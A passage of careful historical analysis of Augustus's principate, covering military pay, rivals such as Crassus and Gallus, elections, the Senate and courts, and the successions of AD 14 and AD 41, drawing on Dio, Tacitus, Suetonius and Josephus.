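The total leaves out the fleets, emperors' special gifts to soldiers, and the pay of officers, who earned far more than their men. But soldiers paid for clothing and weapons out of their wages, so the state recovered part of the cost, and units were often below strength. The number of legions also varied during the reign. The estimate is good enough for comparing orders of magnitude, but not for reconstructing a budget.

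The 1,580 million sesterces that Augustus spent on veterans and treasuries would have covered the legionaries' basic pay for about twelve and a half years. Over the 36 years from 30 BC to AD 6, this spending averaged 44 million a year, about a third of their basic pay. His four payments to the state treasury would have covered that pay for only fourteen months. Weapons and Warfare says that soldiers' wages came from "the imperial purse". This can be right only if the purse included the taxes of the provinces, because even the legacies that Suetonius mentions averaged 70 million a year.

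If Augustus had stopped giving his own money, the soldiers' wages could have continued, at least in principle, because provincial taxpayers funded them. But no public fund for discharge payments existed before AD 6, and the state treasury had needed help even without that burden. The Senate would have had to raise new taxes or evict more people from their land, while tens of thousands of armed men waited for its decision.

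In the provinces where most of the legions were stationed, Augustus's own procurators collected the taxes and paid the soldiers. According to Suetonius, he left a summary of the armed forces and public funds when he died, with the names of the slaves and freedmen who could supply the details. If the Senate had wanted to take over the payroll, it would have had to ask his household for the accounts.

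The military treasury changed this only in part. It gave veterans a claim on a public fund, which made their rewards less dependent on the life of one man. It also protected Augustus's successors by removing the chief way an ambitious general could have won his soldiers' loyalty.

### Crassus and the spoils of honour

A rival would also have needed military glory. Roman nobles had always competed for it, and the greatest prize was the *spolia opima*, or "spoils of honour". A Roman commander who killed the enemy's commander with his own hand could dedicate the dead man's armour in the temple of Jupiter Feretrius. By tradition only three men had done so: Romulus, Cornelius Cossus in the fifth century BC, and Claudius Marcellus in 222 BC.

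In 29 BC Marcus Licinius Crassus qualified, or nearly qualified, for the spolia opima, the honour of dedicating the armour of an enemy leader he had killed himself. Crassus, the grandson of the man who had shared power with Pompey and Caesar, had fought on Antony's side but still became consul with Octavian in 30 BC, and then went out to govern Macedonia. Cassius Dio says that he got the envoys of the Bastarnae, a people from beyond the Danube, drunk enough to reveal their plans, ambushed their army in a forest and killed their king, Deldo. According to Dio, Crassus would have dedicated the armour "had he been general in supreme command".

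This legal reasoning is open to doubt. Crassus was a proconsul, and the Senate voted him a triumph, the victory procession that normally went to commanders with their own imperium. Cossus was an even more awkward precedent, since most writers said he was only a military tribune, a junior officer, when he won his spoils. But the historian Livy reports that Augustus told him otherwise. Augustus had restored the temple and claimed to have read on Cossus's linen breastplate, by then some four centuries old, that Cossus was consul at the time, which would mean Crassus had no precedent.

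Many historians infer that Octavian blocked a claim that would have placed Crassus beside Romulus, just when senators were thinking of giving Octavian the name Romulus. The inference is attractive, but no ancient author says that Crassus asked for the honour. Octavian also allowed him a triumph, celebrated in 27 BC, though according to Dio only Octavian received the title *imperator*, with which soldiers saluted a victorious general. Crassus then disappears from the record. His family did not suffer, since a Marcus Licinius Crassus, probably his adopted son, was consul in 14 BC.

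### The fall of Gallus

Cornelius Gallus was a much less likely rival, because he owed his whole position to Octavian. As prefect of Egypt he put down a revolt in the south and crossed the old frontier. A stone from the island of Philae, dated 29 BC, celebrates these victories in Latin, Greek and Egyptian. Dio says that Gallus set up images of himself almost everywhere in Egypt, inscribed his achievements on the pyramids and gossiped about Augustus (*Roman History* 53.23).

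Gallus's friend Valerius Largus denounced him. Augustus barred Gallus from the emperor's provinces, and other accusers then came forward. The Senate voted that the courts should convict him, and that he should go into exile and forfeit his estate to Augustus. Gallus killed himself before the decrees took effect, in 27 or 26 BC. Suetonius says that Augustus praised the senators for their loyalty but wept, and complained that he alone could not be as angry with his friends as he wished.

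Ammianus, writing in the fourth century AD, gives a different reason for the suicide (*History* 17.4.5). He says that Gallus had plundered the province and feared the angry nobles whom the emperor had put in charge of the investigation. The two accounts are compatible, since a governor could be both boastful and corrupt, and senators had their own reason to resent a knight who governed a country they could not enter. Neither author says that Gallus planned a revolt.

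His fall shows how weak the governor of Rome's richest province was without Augustus's favour. Gallus had legions, grain and treasure, but no source reports that any soldier tried to help him. Augustus did not need to order his death, because the senators brought it about once he had withdrawn his friendship. Cassius Dio remarks in *Roman History* 53.24 that the people who had flattered Gallus went over to Largus, and would have condemned Largus just as readily. Proculeius, a friend of Augustus, once met Largus and covered his own nose and mouth, to suggest that it was not safe even to breathe in front of him.

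### The last ordinary triumph

On 27 March 19 BC Lucius Cornelius Balbus, from Gades (now Cádiz in Spain), held a triumph in Rome for defeating the Garamantes, a Saharan people, as proconsul of Africa. His is the last name on the list of triumphs carved in stone in the Forum during Augustus's reign. Nobody outside the ruling family held a full triumph again under Augustus or his immediate successors.

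Generals of Agrippa's rank were no longer allowed triumphs, although no source records a law against it. Cassius Dio believes the change began with Agrippa himself, who refused a triumph for his victories in Spain in 19 BC and another in 14 BC, and did not report his successes to the Senate. Other generals copied him in sending no reports. Instead of triumphs, they received "triumphal honours", which included the right to wear a triumphing general's dress on certain occasions, but no procession.

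Agrippa's example made it embarrassing for lesser men to ask for a triumph, but the legal position of legates was at least as important. They fought under Augustus's imperium, so their victories were formally his. Octavian had already applied a similar principle in 29 BC, when he celebrated a triumph for victories that his general Gaius Carrinas had won in Gaul, although Carrinas also triumphed for them. In the *Res Gestae* Augustus records that the Senate decreed thanksgivings to the gods 55 times for successes that he or his legates had won, for a total of 890 days. As the remaining legions passed from proconsuls to legates, hardly any commanders could still legally claim a victory of their own.

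Augustus restricted military honours even for his stepsons. The Senate voted Tiberius a triumph for his campaign in Pannonia in 12 BC, but Augustus allowed him only triumphal honours. When soldiers saluted Drusus as *imperator* the next year, Augustus withheld the title from him and added the salutation to his own total. Tiberius did not celebrate a triumph until 7 BC.

By AD 7 Tiberius commanded the largest army in the empire, against the rebels in Dalmatia and Pannonia. Dio writes that Augustus suspected him of prolonging the war to stay under arms, and sent the young Germanicus to join him with a force that included freed slaves. Dio could not have known what Augustus suspected, and the war was serious enough to explain the reinforcements. But the only general Dio could imagine as a threat to the emperor by then was Tiberius, Augustus's adopted son.

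## What the Senate, elections and courts still did

By the last years of Augustus's reign, no senator could realistically have raised an army against him. Yet senators commanded most of his legions and governed most of the provinces, because Rome had few other men who could do the work. This is the main practical reason the magistracies, the Senate and the courts continued, and why they still had some real decisions to make.

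### Why Augustus needed senators

Rome had no civil service. Devereaux points out that premodern states had few literate men with experience of running large organisations, and that in Rome only the Senate reliably supplied them. Each province needed a governor and a financial official, each legion eventually got its own commander, and the city needed men to run the courts and the treasury. Senators learned this work by holding the magistracies in a set order, and elections kept out some incompetent candidates.

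The number of junior magistrates suited the Senate of 600 members that Augustus settled on in 18 BC. Twenty quaestors entered the Senate each year, and if each sat for thirty years, it would have 20 × 30 = 600 members.

Augustus could also use knights, as he did in Egypt, and his own freedmen, but the case of Licinus shows the risk of relying on freedmen. Licinus was a Gaul who had been Julius Caesar's slave, and Augustus made him procurator of Gaul. According to Cassius Dio, some communities there paid their tribute monthly, so Licinus argued that December was only the tenth month, as its name implies, and demanded payment for two more. The Gauls protested. Augustus was ashamed of having employed Licinus and concealed some of his actions. Licinus escaped punishment by showing Augustus the treasure and claiming he had collected it to keep the Gauls from financing a revolt.

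Senators could be greedy too, but they also expected a share in government, and a group of senators had killed Caesar. Holding office gave them a reason to accept Augustus. Even a consulship with little power was worth having, because the best governorships and commands went to former praetors and consuls.

The table gives one matter that each institution still settled under Augustus and one that it no longer did.

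| Institution | Still settled | No longer settled |
|---|---|---|
| Consulship | Which candidates could stand, when a consul presided | Who commanded the main armies |
| Tribunate | Whether the Senate could pass a formal decree | Whether Augustus got his way |
| Assemblies | Contests in which Augustus had no favourite | Contests in which he had one |
| Senate | Many trials, embassies and details of law | Its own membership |
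| Courts | Ordinary lawsuits | How freely an accuser could attack Augustus's friends |
| People's provinces | Who governed Asia or Africa in a normal year, by lot | Who governed them in an emergency |

### The election riots and Egnatius Rufus

The two rivals whom Augustus rebuked in Sicily were competing for a consulship of 21 BC that the people had kept open for him. He did not choose between them, and after more rioting the voters elected one of them, Quintus Lepidus. Even Agrippa, who was governing the city, could not settle a dispute over the prefect who took charge during a religious festival, and the post stayed empty that year.

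Dio concluded that the Romans could no longer sustain a democracy, since they rioted over elections in which they had little say. But the riots suggest that voters still thought the result depended on them. In 19 BC the people again kept a consulship open for Augustus, and he again declined it. Deadly riots then led him to name the second consul himself. During the riots, the Senate voted a guard for the first consul, Gaius Sentius Saturninus, but he refused to use it.

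During these years Marcus Egnatius Rufus tried to become consul through his own popularity. As aedile he put out fires with his own slaves and hired men. According to Cassius Dio, the people repaid his expenses and elected him praetor, although the law did not allow it. He then published a notice boasting that he had handed the city over intact to his successor, which annoyed Augustus.

Smith's *A Dictionary of Greek and Roman biography and mythology* (1890) dates Egnatius's aedileship to 20 BC and his attempt at the consulship to the elections for 18 BC. Dio places the story several years earlier. An earlier date for the aedileship fits better, because in 22 BC Augustus gave the aediles 600 slaves to fight fires, apparently in response to Egnatius.

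The consul Sentius refused to accept Egnatius as a candidate. Velleius Paterculus, in his *Compendium of Roman History* (translated 1924), adds that Sentius swore not to declare Egnatius elected even if the people voted for him. Egnatius then joined a plot with other bankrupt men and died in prison. Velleius calls him more like a gladiator than a senator, but Velleius served the dynasty and had good reason to discredit a plotter.

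Sentius was using an old power of the consul who presided over elections. No source records that Augustus, who was in the East, told him to do so. Sentius stopped a popular politician by republican means, but Augustus also disliked the man, so we cannot tell from this case whether a consul could have kept out a candidate whom Augustus supported.

Augustus later took firefighting away from the elected magistrates. In 7 BC he put the firefighting slaves under supervisors of the city's districts, and in AD 6 he organised seven divisions of freedmen under a knight. Dio says that Augustus expected to disband these night-watchmen soon but kept them because they were so useful. An aedile could no longer win a following by fighting fires, as Egnatius had.

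### How Augustus influenced the vote

Powerful men canvassed for their friends under the Republic, and Augustus continued the custom. Suetonius, in *The Twelve Caesars* (2010 translation), says that Augustus went round the voting tribes with his candidates, asked for support in the traditional way, and cast his own vote like any other citizen. Unlike other canvassers, however, he commanded the legions and could advance or end a senator's career.

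According to Cassius Dio (*Roman History* 53.21), Augustus nominated some of the magistrates and left the others to the voters, while making sure that nobody unfit or corrupt took office. The assemblies still met, Dio writes, "but nothing was done that did not please Caesar".

Bribery shows that voters still had choices to make, since candidates would have had no reason to buy votes that decided nothing. In 18 BC Augustus passed a law that barred anyone guilty of bribery from office for five years. Ten years later accusers claimed that both consuls and all the other magistrates had won office through bribery. Dio says that Augustus pretended not to know, because he wanted neither to punish them nor to pardon them if they were convicted. He made future candidates pay a deposit, which they would lose if they broke the rules. On election days he also gave a thousand sesterces to each member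 of the two tribes to which his families belonged, so that they would not expect money from the candidates.

The voters could also embarrass Augustus by giving his family more honour than he thought wise. In 6 BC, without his prompting, they elected his grandson and adopted son Gaius consul, although the boy was only about fourteen. Augustus was annoyed and told them that a consul should be old enough to resist the passions of the crowd. He gave Gaius a priesthood instead and delayed his consulship until AD 1.

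### More consuls, shorter terms

Augustus needed more former consuls than two consulships a year could supply. Suetonius reports that he asked to have two colleagues instead of one whenever he was consul. A general outcry stopped him, but the objectors were insisting on his superiority, since they said that sharing the office with even one man already lowered his dignity.

Augustus let more men become consul each year while keeping only two in office at once. From about 5 BC, the two consuls who opened the year usually resigned partway through, and replacements called suffects took over. Four men could now hold the office in a year, enough for one in three of the twelve annual praetors instead of one in six. Devereaux notes that the first pair kept greater prestige because Romans named the year after them.

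Shorter terms weakened the consulship. A consul who served six months had little time to carry out a policy of his own, and he owed the early vacancy to an arrangement Augustus had made. By AD 12 a full year as consul was unusual enough that Dio remarked on Germanicus serving one.

### The law of AD 5 and the transfer to the Senate

In AD 5 the consuls Valerius Messalla and Cornelius Cinna gave their names to a law that changed the order of voting. Cinna was a grandson of Pompey. According to Cassius Dio, Augustus had caught him in a plot and, on his wife Livia's advice, pardoned him and made him consul.

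The law of AD 5 created ten new voting centuries for senators and for those knights who qualified as jurors. They voted before everyone else, and the men they chose were called *destinati*, or designated candidates. The assembly had nearly two hundred centuries, so the new ones got their influence from voting first. In the late Republic, one century chosen by lot had voted first, and its result was announced before the others voted. Romans took the result as an omen, and Cicero claimed that nobody who came first in this vote had ever failed to be elected. The law gave the same advantage to a permanent group of the well-off. Devereaux thinks the new centuries usually presented the assembly with a full list, one name for each post, and that their candidates were almost certain to win.

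Elections were still disorderly after the new law. In AD 7 rival factions caused such disturbances that Augustus appointed all the magistrates himself. This fighting suggests that the first centuries had not already settled every result. The next year Augustus stopped attending the assemblies because of his age and began posting a written notice of the men he recommended.

In AD 14, the first year of Tiberius's reign, the Senate began choosing the magistrates, and the assemblies met only to ratify its choices. Tacitus writes that until then the emperor had decided the most important elections, but the tribes had still decided some of the others. The people complained only in idle talk, he says, and the senators were glad to stop paying and begging for votes.

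This change gave the Senate formal authority to choose the junior magistrates who would become its own members, although the emperor could still secure the election of any man he backed. The citizens lost a right they had held for about five centuries, and Tacitus mentions no riot, though they had fought in the streets over a single consulship just over thirty years earlier.

### The tribunate nobody wanted

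The number of men seeking an office is a rough measure of its value. Hardly anyone wanted to be a tribune, but in AD 11 sixteen men wanted to be praetor, and Augustus gave them all places because he did not want to offend anyone during the crisis after Varus's defeat.

While Augustus was in Gaul between 16 and 13 BC, the Senate responded to a shortage of candidates for the tribunate by decreeing that former quaestors under forty should fill it by lot. In 12 BC Augustus had each magistrate nominate a knight with at least a million sesterces, and the plebs chose tribunes from that list. The knights could return to their old rank afterwards. Dio explains the shortage by saying that the power of the office "had been abolished". Tribunes still had their veto in law, but Dio is right in practice, since Augustus had a tribune's powers for life and few tribunes would have dared to oppose him.

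Tribunes still used their veto against the Senate. Cassius Dio writes that under Augustus's rules of 9 BC, when a tribune blocked a decree, the senators could record their opinion as an *auctoritas*. This showed what they wanted but had no force until they ratified it properly.

A tribune's personal protection also held when Augustus had most reason to ignore it. In 2 BC he discovered that his daughter Julia had been sleeping with several prominent men, and he was furious enough to tell the Senate. He banished her. One of the men, Mark Antony's son Iullus Antonius, was put to death. Another was a tribune, and his accusers waited until his year in office ended before trying him.

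### Who could sit in the Senate

After the civil wars the Senate had more than a thousand members. Augustus had already reduced it by 28 BC, and in 18 BC he tried again with a method meant to spread the blame. Under oath, he picked the thirty men he thought best. Each wrote down five names, excluding his relatives, and one of each five, drawn by lot, became a senator. The thirty new senators then repeated the process. At thirty men a round, it would have taken ten rounds to reach the 300 members Augustus wanted and twenty to reach 600.

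After abuses occurred, Augustus stopped trusting the quaestors with the lists and chose the remaining members of the Senate himself. He also abandoned the target of 300 because so many senators feared losing their seats. This is one of the clearer cases in which their displeasure changed his mind.

Some of the men Augustus left out of the Senate protested. One tore his clothes in the chamber, listed his campaigns and showed his scars. A sitting senator offered to give up his seat to his father, who had been removed. Augustus revised the list again, and let the men he had excluded keep a senator's dress and stand for office. Most of them eventually returned to the Senate.

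Augustus was afraid during these revisions. Suetonius says that at one of them he wore a breastplate under his tunic and a sword at his side, with ten trusted senators around his chair. He cites the historian Cremutius Cordus as saying that senators could approach only one at a time, after their clothes were searched.

Antistius Labeo tested how far a senator could go. In 18 BC, when he was one of the men naming senators, he chose Lepidus, the former triumvir, whom Augustus hated and liked to humiliate in the Senate. Augustus accused Labeo of breaking his oath. Labeo asked what harm there was in keeping a man whom Augustus still allowed to be high priest, and Augustus let the matter drop. Even Labeo was less outspoken when someone proposed that senators take turns guarding Augustus at night. He excused himself on the grounds that he snored. Dio thought that he was unwilling to support the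 idea but did not dare to oppose it.

By 13 BC Augustus was having trouble filling the Senate. He had raised the property requirement to one million sesterces, and sons and grandsons of senators were swearing that they did not qualify. He examined men under thirty-five, inspecting their bodies himself and taking sworn statements about their property, and forced those who were fit and rich enough to join. He also gave money to some who fell short. In AD 4 he raised the fortunes of about eighty men to 1.2 million sesterces each, so they owed him their rank as well as their careers.

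Senate attendance was also poor. Augustus increased the fines for lateness in 17 BC, and in 11 BC he ended the rule that a decree needed at least 400 senators present. In 9 BC he fixed two regular meetings a month, forbade courts to sit at the same time, and raised the fines for absence. If too many senators were absent, they drew lots and one in five paid the fine. Senators had many reasons to stay away, and one was probably that their votes seldom changed anything.

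### The council and the debates

Augustus prepared the Senate's business with a small council that included the consuls, one member of each of the other boards of magistrates, and fifteen senators drawn by lot for six months at a time. Cassius Dio says that most laws reached the other senators through this group, although Augustus took some matters directly to the full Senate.

Most members of Augustus's advisory council were chosen by lot and changed twice a year, so he could not fill it with friends. Through it he also learned what senators would resist before he committed himself in public. In 9 BC he posted drafts of his laws in the Senate house and let senators come in two at a time to read them and suggest changes. When he spoke in a debate, he was usually among the last, so that others would not simply repeat his opinion.

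Augustus sometimes gave way. His marriage laws, which penalised people who stayed single, met such resistance that he had to soften many clauses and allow widows and widowers three years to remarry. Senators asked him for stricter rules on sexual conduct, pointedly alluding to his own affairs. He told them to instruct their wives as he instructed his, and they pressed him to say what he told Livia. The pressure worked because Augustus wanted people to obey these laws at home, where soldiers could do little to enforce them.

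By AD 13 Augustus was too old to attend the Senate often, so he changed his council, asking for twenty advisers who would serve for a year. The Senate voted that any decision he made with these advisers, along with Tiberius, the consuls, his adopted grandsons and anyone else he invited, would count as a decision of the whole Senate. Cassius Dio, in *Roman History, 56*, remarks that this gave Augustus only what he already had in practice. It was still a large formal change, because a meeting at his house, with guests he chose, could now make decisions on the Senate's behalf.

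### Courts and provinces

Most lawsuits did not involve Augustus. Praetors still ran the courts, and he enlarged the pool of jurors by adding a fourth panel of less wealthy men for small claims. When he sat with other judges, he had one vote. He also heard cases himself, sometimes until nightfall. The right to assign appeals now belonged to him, and each year he passed those from citizens to the city praetor and those from foreigners to former consuls.

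Augustus intervened when a case involved people close to him. In 12 BC an accuser in an adultery trial abused Apuleius and Maecenas, who were helping the defendant. Augustus entered the court, sat down in the praetor's chair, forbade the accuser to insult his relatives or friends, and left. Dio says he took no harsh measures. The senators voted him statues for this and other acts.

In 8 BC Augustus kept a rule while removing its effect. Roman courts were not allowed to torture slaves for evidence against their own masters. Augustus ordered that a slave whose evidence was wanted in such a case be sold to the state or to him, so that the slave no longer belonged to the accused. Some people objected that the change of owner made the old protection worthless. Others defended the order because conspirators had been using the rule to protect themselves.

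Governors of the people's provinces were still chosen by lot and served for a year. These posts were valuable. Asia and Africa were among the richest provinces, and Devereaux estimates that the people's provinces and Italy together may have held about half of the empire's population. But after a number of cities revolted around AD 6, governors were appointed instead of drawn by lot, and the same men served for two years. In Sardinia, which pirates were attacking, knights with soldiers governed for some years instead of a senator. In AD 11 Augustus forbade all subject peoples to honour a governor during his term or for sixty days afterwards, because some governors had been arranging their own testimonials. The rule protected provincials from pressure and made it harder for a senator to build a reputation abroad.

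### What outsiders could no longer learn

Julius Caesar began publishing the Senate's proceedings as consul in 59 BC, and Augustus ended the practice. Suetonius, who reports this, gives no date or reason. The Senate still kept minutes, and in 11 BC Augustus made the quaestors responsible for the records of its decrees, after assistants of the tribunes and aediles had made mistakes. But citizens outside the Senate could no longer read what senators had said, and the council that prepared the Senate's business met in private.

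Cassius Dio thought that secrecy under the emperors changed what historians could know. Under the Republic, he writes in chapter 19 of Book 53, public business came before the Senate and people. Many writers recorded it, so a reader could correct one man's bias by comparing other accounts and the public records. Afterwards, he says, most things happened in secret, and people distrusted even the published versions because they could not check them. He also blamed the size of the empire, which made accurate reporting difficult.

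The loss of public knowledge was greatest for alleged conspiracies. Dio says that people outside the government cannot know the truth about them, because everyone suspects a ruler who punishes plotters of acting from spite, however just the punishment. He therefore chose to repeat the official version, and to say whether he believed it only when the facts were obvious. Velleius gives a hostile account of Egnatius Rufus, and no defence by Rufus survives.

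## Two tests of the old powers, AD 14 and AD 41

While Augustus lived, the Senate never had to decide whether Rome should have a ruler. It could have taken up the question when he died at Nola, in southern Italy, on 19 August AD 14, but no senator proposed doing without a successor. It had another chance in January AD 41, when officers of the Praetorian Guard murdered his great-grandson, the emperor Caligula. This time one of the consuls proposed doing without a new emperor, and for about two days soldiers supported him and his colleague.

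### A successor who already had the powers

When Augustus expected to die in 23 BC, he had no legal position to leave to an heir. By AD 14 he had solved this problem. He adopted Tiberius in AD 4 and had the Senate give him the tribunician power, which Tiberius received again in AD 13, according to *Roman History, 56*. Velleius records that by then Tiberius also had a command equal to Augustus's in all the provinces and armies.

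Tiberius held these powers in his own right, so they did not end when Augustus died, and the Senate had no vacancy to fill. To end one-man rule, the Senate would have had to strip him of powers he lawfully held, probably by a vote of the people, and he could have vetoed the bill.

In Dio's account, Tiberius's son Drusus read the Senate a document in which Augustus urged the Romans to share public business among all capable men and never to let it depend on one person. Otherwise someone might aim at tyranny, or the state might collapse when one man fell. A senator who wanted a different system could have quoted Augustus in support. But *The Annals of Tacitus* mentions only the advice not to expand the empire, so Dio may be passing on a later invention.

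Tiberius used his powers at once. He summoned the Senate by his tribunician power, in a short and modest notice about his father's funeral. He also gave the Guard its watchword and wrote to the armies as their commander. Tacitus remarks that Tiberius hesitated only when he spoke in the Senate.

One early incident showed how little the Senate could investigate. Soldiers killed Agrippa Postumus, Augustus's last surviving grandson, on the island where he lived in exile. When the officer reported that he had carried out the order, Tiberius denied giving it and told him to answer for the killing to the Senate. Sallustius Crispus, who had sent the written order, feared being blamed. He warned Tiberius's mother Livia that an empire's accounts balance only if one man receives them, and no public inquiry followed.

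### The oaths

The consuls were the first to swear loyalty to Tiberius. Seius Strabo, who commanded the Guard, and Gaius Turranius, who ran the grain supply, swore next in the consuls' presence, followed by the Senate, the soldiers and the people. Tacitus explains that Tiberius began everything with the consuls, as if the old constitution still existed. But Strabo and Turranius, who swore before the other senators, were knights in posts that Augustus had created, and they controlled the city's food supply and the nearest troops.

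Oaths like this had spread since 32 BC, when Italy and the western provinces swore to follow Octavian against Antony. An inscription from northern Turkey preserves the words of one taken at Gangra on 6 March 3 BC by the people of Paphlagonia and the Romans who did business among them. They swore by Zeus, Earth, Sun, all the gods and Augustus. They promised lifelong loyalty to Augustus, his children and his descendants. They would share the family's friends and enemies, risk their own lives and their children's for it, and report any plot they heard of. They called down destruction on themselves and their families if they broke the oath.

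The oath sworn in Paphlagonia in 3 BC mentions no magistracy, law or Senate. It promised loyalty to Augustus's descendants, although nobody could inherit a Roman magistracy. It did not cover Tiberius, who was then only a stepson living out of favour on Rhodes, but his adoption in AD 4 brought him within oaths of this kind. Paphlagonia had been a kingdom until a few years earlier, so its people were used to dynasties. Their oath is therefore weaker evidence of what citizens in Rome would have accepted, but the Roman businessmen at Gangra took it too.

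At the first meeting of the Senate after Augustus's death, a former consul, Valerius Messalla, proposed that everyone should renew the oath to Tiberius each year. Tiberius asked whether Messalla was acting on his instructions. Messalla replied that the idea was his own, and that on public matters he would always follow his own judgment, even if he gave offence. Tacitus called this the only kind of flattery left.

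Magistrates also swore to uphold the official acts of Augustus. Cassius Dio (*Roman History* 60.10) reports that in AD 42, twenty-eight years after Augustus died, the emperor Claudius took this oath as consul and required it of others, but would not let anyone swear to uphold his own acts.

### "What part of the State?"

After the funeral and the vote to make Augustus a god, the senators begged Tiberius to take his place. Tiberius answered that only Augustus had been equal to the task, and that a state with so many distinguished men should not put everything on one of them. Taken literally, this was an offer to share the government from the man best placed to do it. Tacitus says the senators' only fear was that they might seem to understand him.

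Tiberius then said he would take charge of whatever part of the state the Senate gave him. Asinius Gallus, a former consul, asked which part he wanted. Tiberius was silent for a moment and replied that it would not be modest to choose. In Cassius Dio's version (*Roman History* 57.2), he asked how the same man could both divide the state and choose his share. Gallus saw that Tiberius was angry and explained he had only meant to show that nobody could divide the empire.

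Any real division of power would have required the Senate to settle the question Gallus had asked, but no one pursued it. Gallus died in custody nineteen years later, though not necessarily because of the question. Both historians give Tiberius an older reason to hate Gallus, who had married Vipsania, the wife Augustus had made Tiberius divorce.

Another senator, Mamercus Scaurus, said he had hopes because Tiberius had not used his tribune's veto against the consuls' motion. This was legally accurate, and it deeply offended Tiberius, who neither vetoed the motion nor clearly accepted it. According to Tacitus, he gradually stopped refusing but never admitted that he had taken on the empire. Historians therefore cannot easily date the start of his reign.

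Tacitus thought Tiberius was feigning reluctance, partly to find out what the leading men felt. Tiberius may have been partly sincere, since he had already abandoned public life once, for seven years on Rhodes. Cassius Dio (*Roman History* 57.3) suggests a practical motive. Tiberius had secured the soldiers in Italy by oaths, but he distrusted the legions in Pannonia and Germany, and he hoped to save himself by retiring if they rebelled and won. He therefore had reason to care more about news from the frontiers than about the vote in the Senate.

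### The mutinies

Three legions mutinied in Pannonia, south of the Danube. They wanted discharge after sixteen years and a denarius a day, which would have raised their pay from 900 sesterces a year to about 1,460. Tiberius sent his son Drusus, who told them that the Senate would have to consider their demands. The soldiers asked why the emperor consulted the Senate about their rewards but never about their punishments or battles.

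Germanicus commanded eight legions on the Rhine, and the four on the lower river mutinied first. Cassius Dio says in *Roman History, 57.5* that the soldiers saluted Germanicus as emperor. When he drew his sword and threatened to kill himself, a soldier offered him a sharper one. He refused the throne and won the soldiers over with concessions in a letter written in Tiberius's name. Dio believed that Germanicus could have taken power, and that Tiberius feared him more afterwards.

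A delegation from the Senate then reached Germanicus's headquarters. The soldiers suspected that it had come to cancel the concessions, and they nearly killed its leader, the former consul Munatius Plancus, who clung to the legion's standards for protection. The mutineers could have appealed to the Senate against Tiberius, but they treated its envoys as enemies, and those who wanted a new ruler wanted another member of the same family.

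### Who had seen the Republic?

Describing Rome shortly before Augustus's death, Tacitus writes that the younger men had been born since Actium and many of the older ones during the civil wars. He asks how many were left who had seen the *res publica*. Latin has no word for "the" or "a", so translators have to decide what he meant. One version has "the republic", another has "a republic", and *The Annals of Imperial Rome* has "truly Republican government".

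The calculation depends on which Republic he meant. In the table, a man must have been at least fifteen at the time of an event to count as remembering the politics before it.

| Event | Born by | Minimum age in AD 14 | Minimum age in AD 41 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Civil war begins, 49 BC | 64 BC | 77 | 104 |
| Lex Titia, 43 BC | 58 BC | 71 | 98 |
| Actium, 31 BC | 46 BC | 59 | 86 |
| Transfer of powers, 27 BC | 42 BC | 55 | 82 |
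| Augustus resigns as consul, 23 BC | 38 BC | 51 | 78 |

Historians usually estimate Roman ages from model life tables for populations with a life expectancy at birth of about twenty-five. In such a population, roughly half of people are over twenty-five, one in ten is over fifty-five, and two in a hundred are over seventy. If the 600 senators had the same spread of ages as people over twenty-five, about 24 (600 × 2/50) were old enough in AD 14 to remember politics before the lex Titia, and perhaps 120 remembered politics before January 27 BC.

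Tacitus's remark is therefore accurate if he meant the Republic before the triumvirs, but exaggerated if he meant the years before the settlement. This suggests he did not count the 30s BC as part of the Republic.

At Augustus's funeral, soldiers stood guard, and onlookers who remembered the day of Caesar's murder fifty-seven years earlier, or had heard about it from their parents, made fun of the precaution. While Augustus was dying, some people had talked about freedom, but more, Tacitus says, were afraid of war. The oldest Romans had seen free elections in their youth and then nearly twenty years of civil war, so their memories did not all favour a return to the Republic.

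### Two days in January AD 41

Tiberius died in AD 37, and Caligula, the son of Germanicus, succeeded him. His cruelty turned some of his own officers against him. On 24 January AD 41 the Guard tribune Cassius Chaerea and several others killed him in a palace passage.

The fullest account is by Josephus, a Jewish historian who wrote about fifty years later (*The Works of Flavius Josephus*). Wiseman (2013), who translated this part of Josephus's *Antiquities*, says it incorporates a detailed contemporary report. Josephus's shorter account in an earlier work differs from this one.

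The consuls, Sentius Saturninus and Pomponius Secundus, quickly published an edict denouncing Caligula, told the people and the soldiers to go home, and promised lighter burdens to the people and rewards to the soldiers. Suetonius writes in *The Life of Claudius, 10–17* that they occupied the Forum and the Capitol with the city cohorts, the troops that policed Rome, and were determined to maintain liberty. Josephus counts four cohorts on their side in the *Antiquities*, but three in *The Wars of the Jews, 2.204–2.222*.

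Saturninus told the Senate that it had recovered its liberty, though perhaps only for a short time. He had been born too late to remember the earlier liberty. He blamed Julius Caesar for destroying the old government and the senators for failing to contradict later emperors. When he finished, another senator jumped up and pulled a ring with Caligula's portrait from Saturninus's finger, which Saturninus had apparently forgotten to remove, and the portrait was quickly broken.

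That night Chaerea asked the consuls for the watchword, and they gave him "Liberty". Josephus says that the consuls had not given the watchword for a hundred years, since the end of the democracy. The figure is round, but it points to 60 BC, when Caesar, Pompey and Crassus formed their alliance, rather than to anything Augustus did.

The Praetorian Guard had meanwhile found Claudius, Caligula's uncle, hiding in the palace. He was about fifty and had spent most of his life in private study. According to Suetonius, a soldier saw his feet under a curtain and hailed him as emperor. The guards carried him to their camp on the edge of the city. Augustus had kept most of the Guard in towns outside Rome, but under Tiberius it had all moved into this one camp.

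According to Josephus, the guards chose Claudius because they thought that a democracy could not manage so large an empire and would not benefit them. They also thought that a senator who took power without their help would owe them nothing, while Claudius would remember who had chosen him.

### Why the Senate gave way

The Senate sent two tribunes of the plebs, Veranius and Brocchus, to tell Claudius to submit to the law. They warned him that the Senate had troops and weapons and could arm slaves. When they saw how many soldiers surrounded him, they fell on their knees, begged him not to start a war, and said that if he wanted to rule, he should at least accept power from the Senate.

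The Senate also consulted Herod Agrippa, a Jewish king then in Rome. He warned that newly freed slaves who could hardly draw a sword would have to fight trained soldiers. He was also secretly advising Claudius. Josephus may exaggerate Agrippa's part, since Suetonius tells the story without him, but the military argument has the same force whoever made it.

The senators also disagreed about what they wanted. Cassius Dio, in *Roman History, 60.1*, writes that some favoured democracy and others monarchy, that the monarchists had different candidates, and that the senators debated all night without result. When the consuls called another meeting before dawn, only about a hundred senators came. Others hid in the city or left for their country estates. At least two of those still active, Minucianus and Valerius Asiaticus, were interested in becoming emperor.

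The soldiers who had sided with the Senate now demanded that it choose a single ruler. In the morning Chaerea tried to speak to them, but they shouted him down, took up their standards and went to join Claudius. Gladiators, rowers from the fleet and the night-watchmen whom Augustus had organised had already gone to the camp. Josephus writes that the consuls were now no different from private citizens. According to Dio, the consuls had been ordering Claudius to obey the people, the Senate and the laws, but once their troops had left they voted him all the remaining powers of an emperor.

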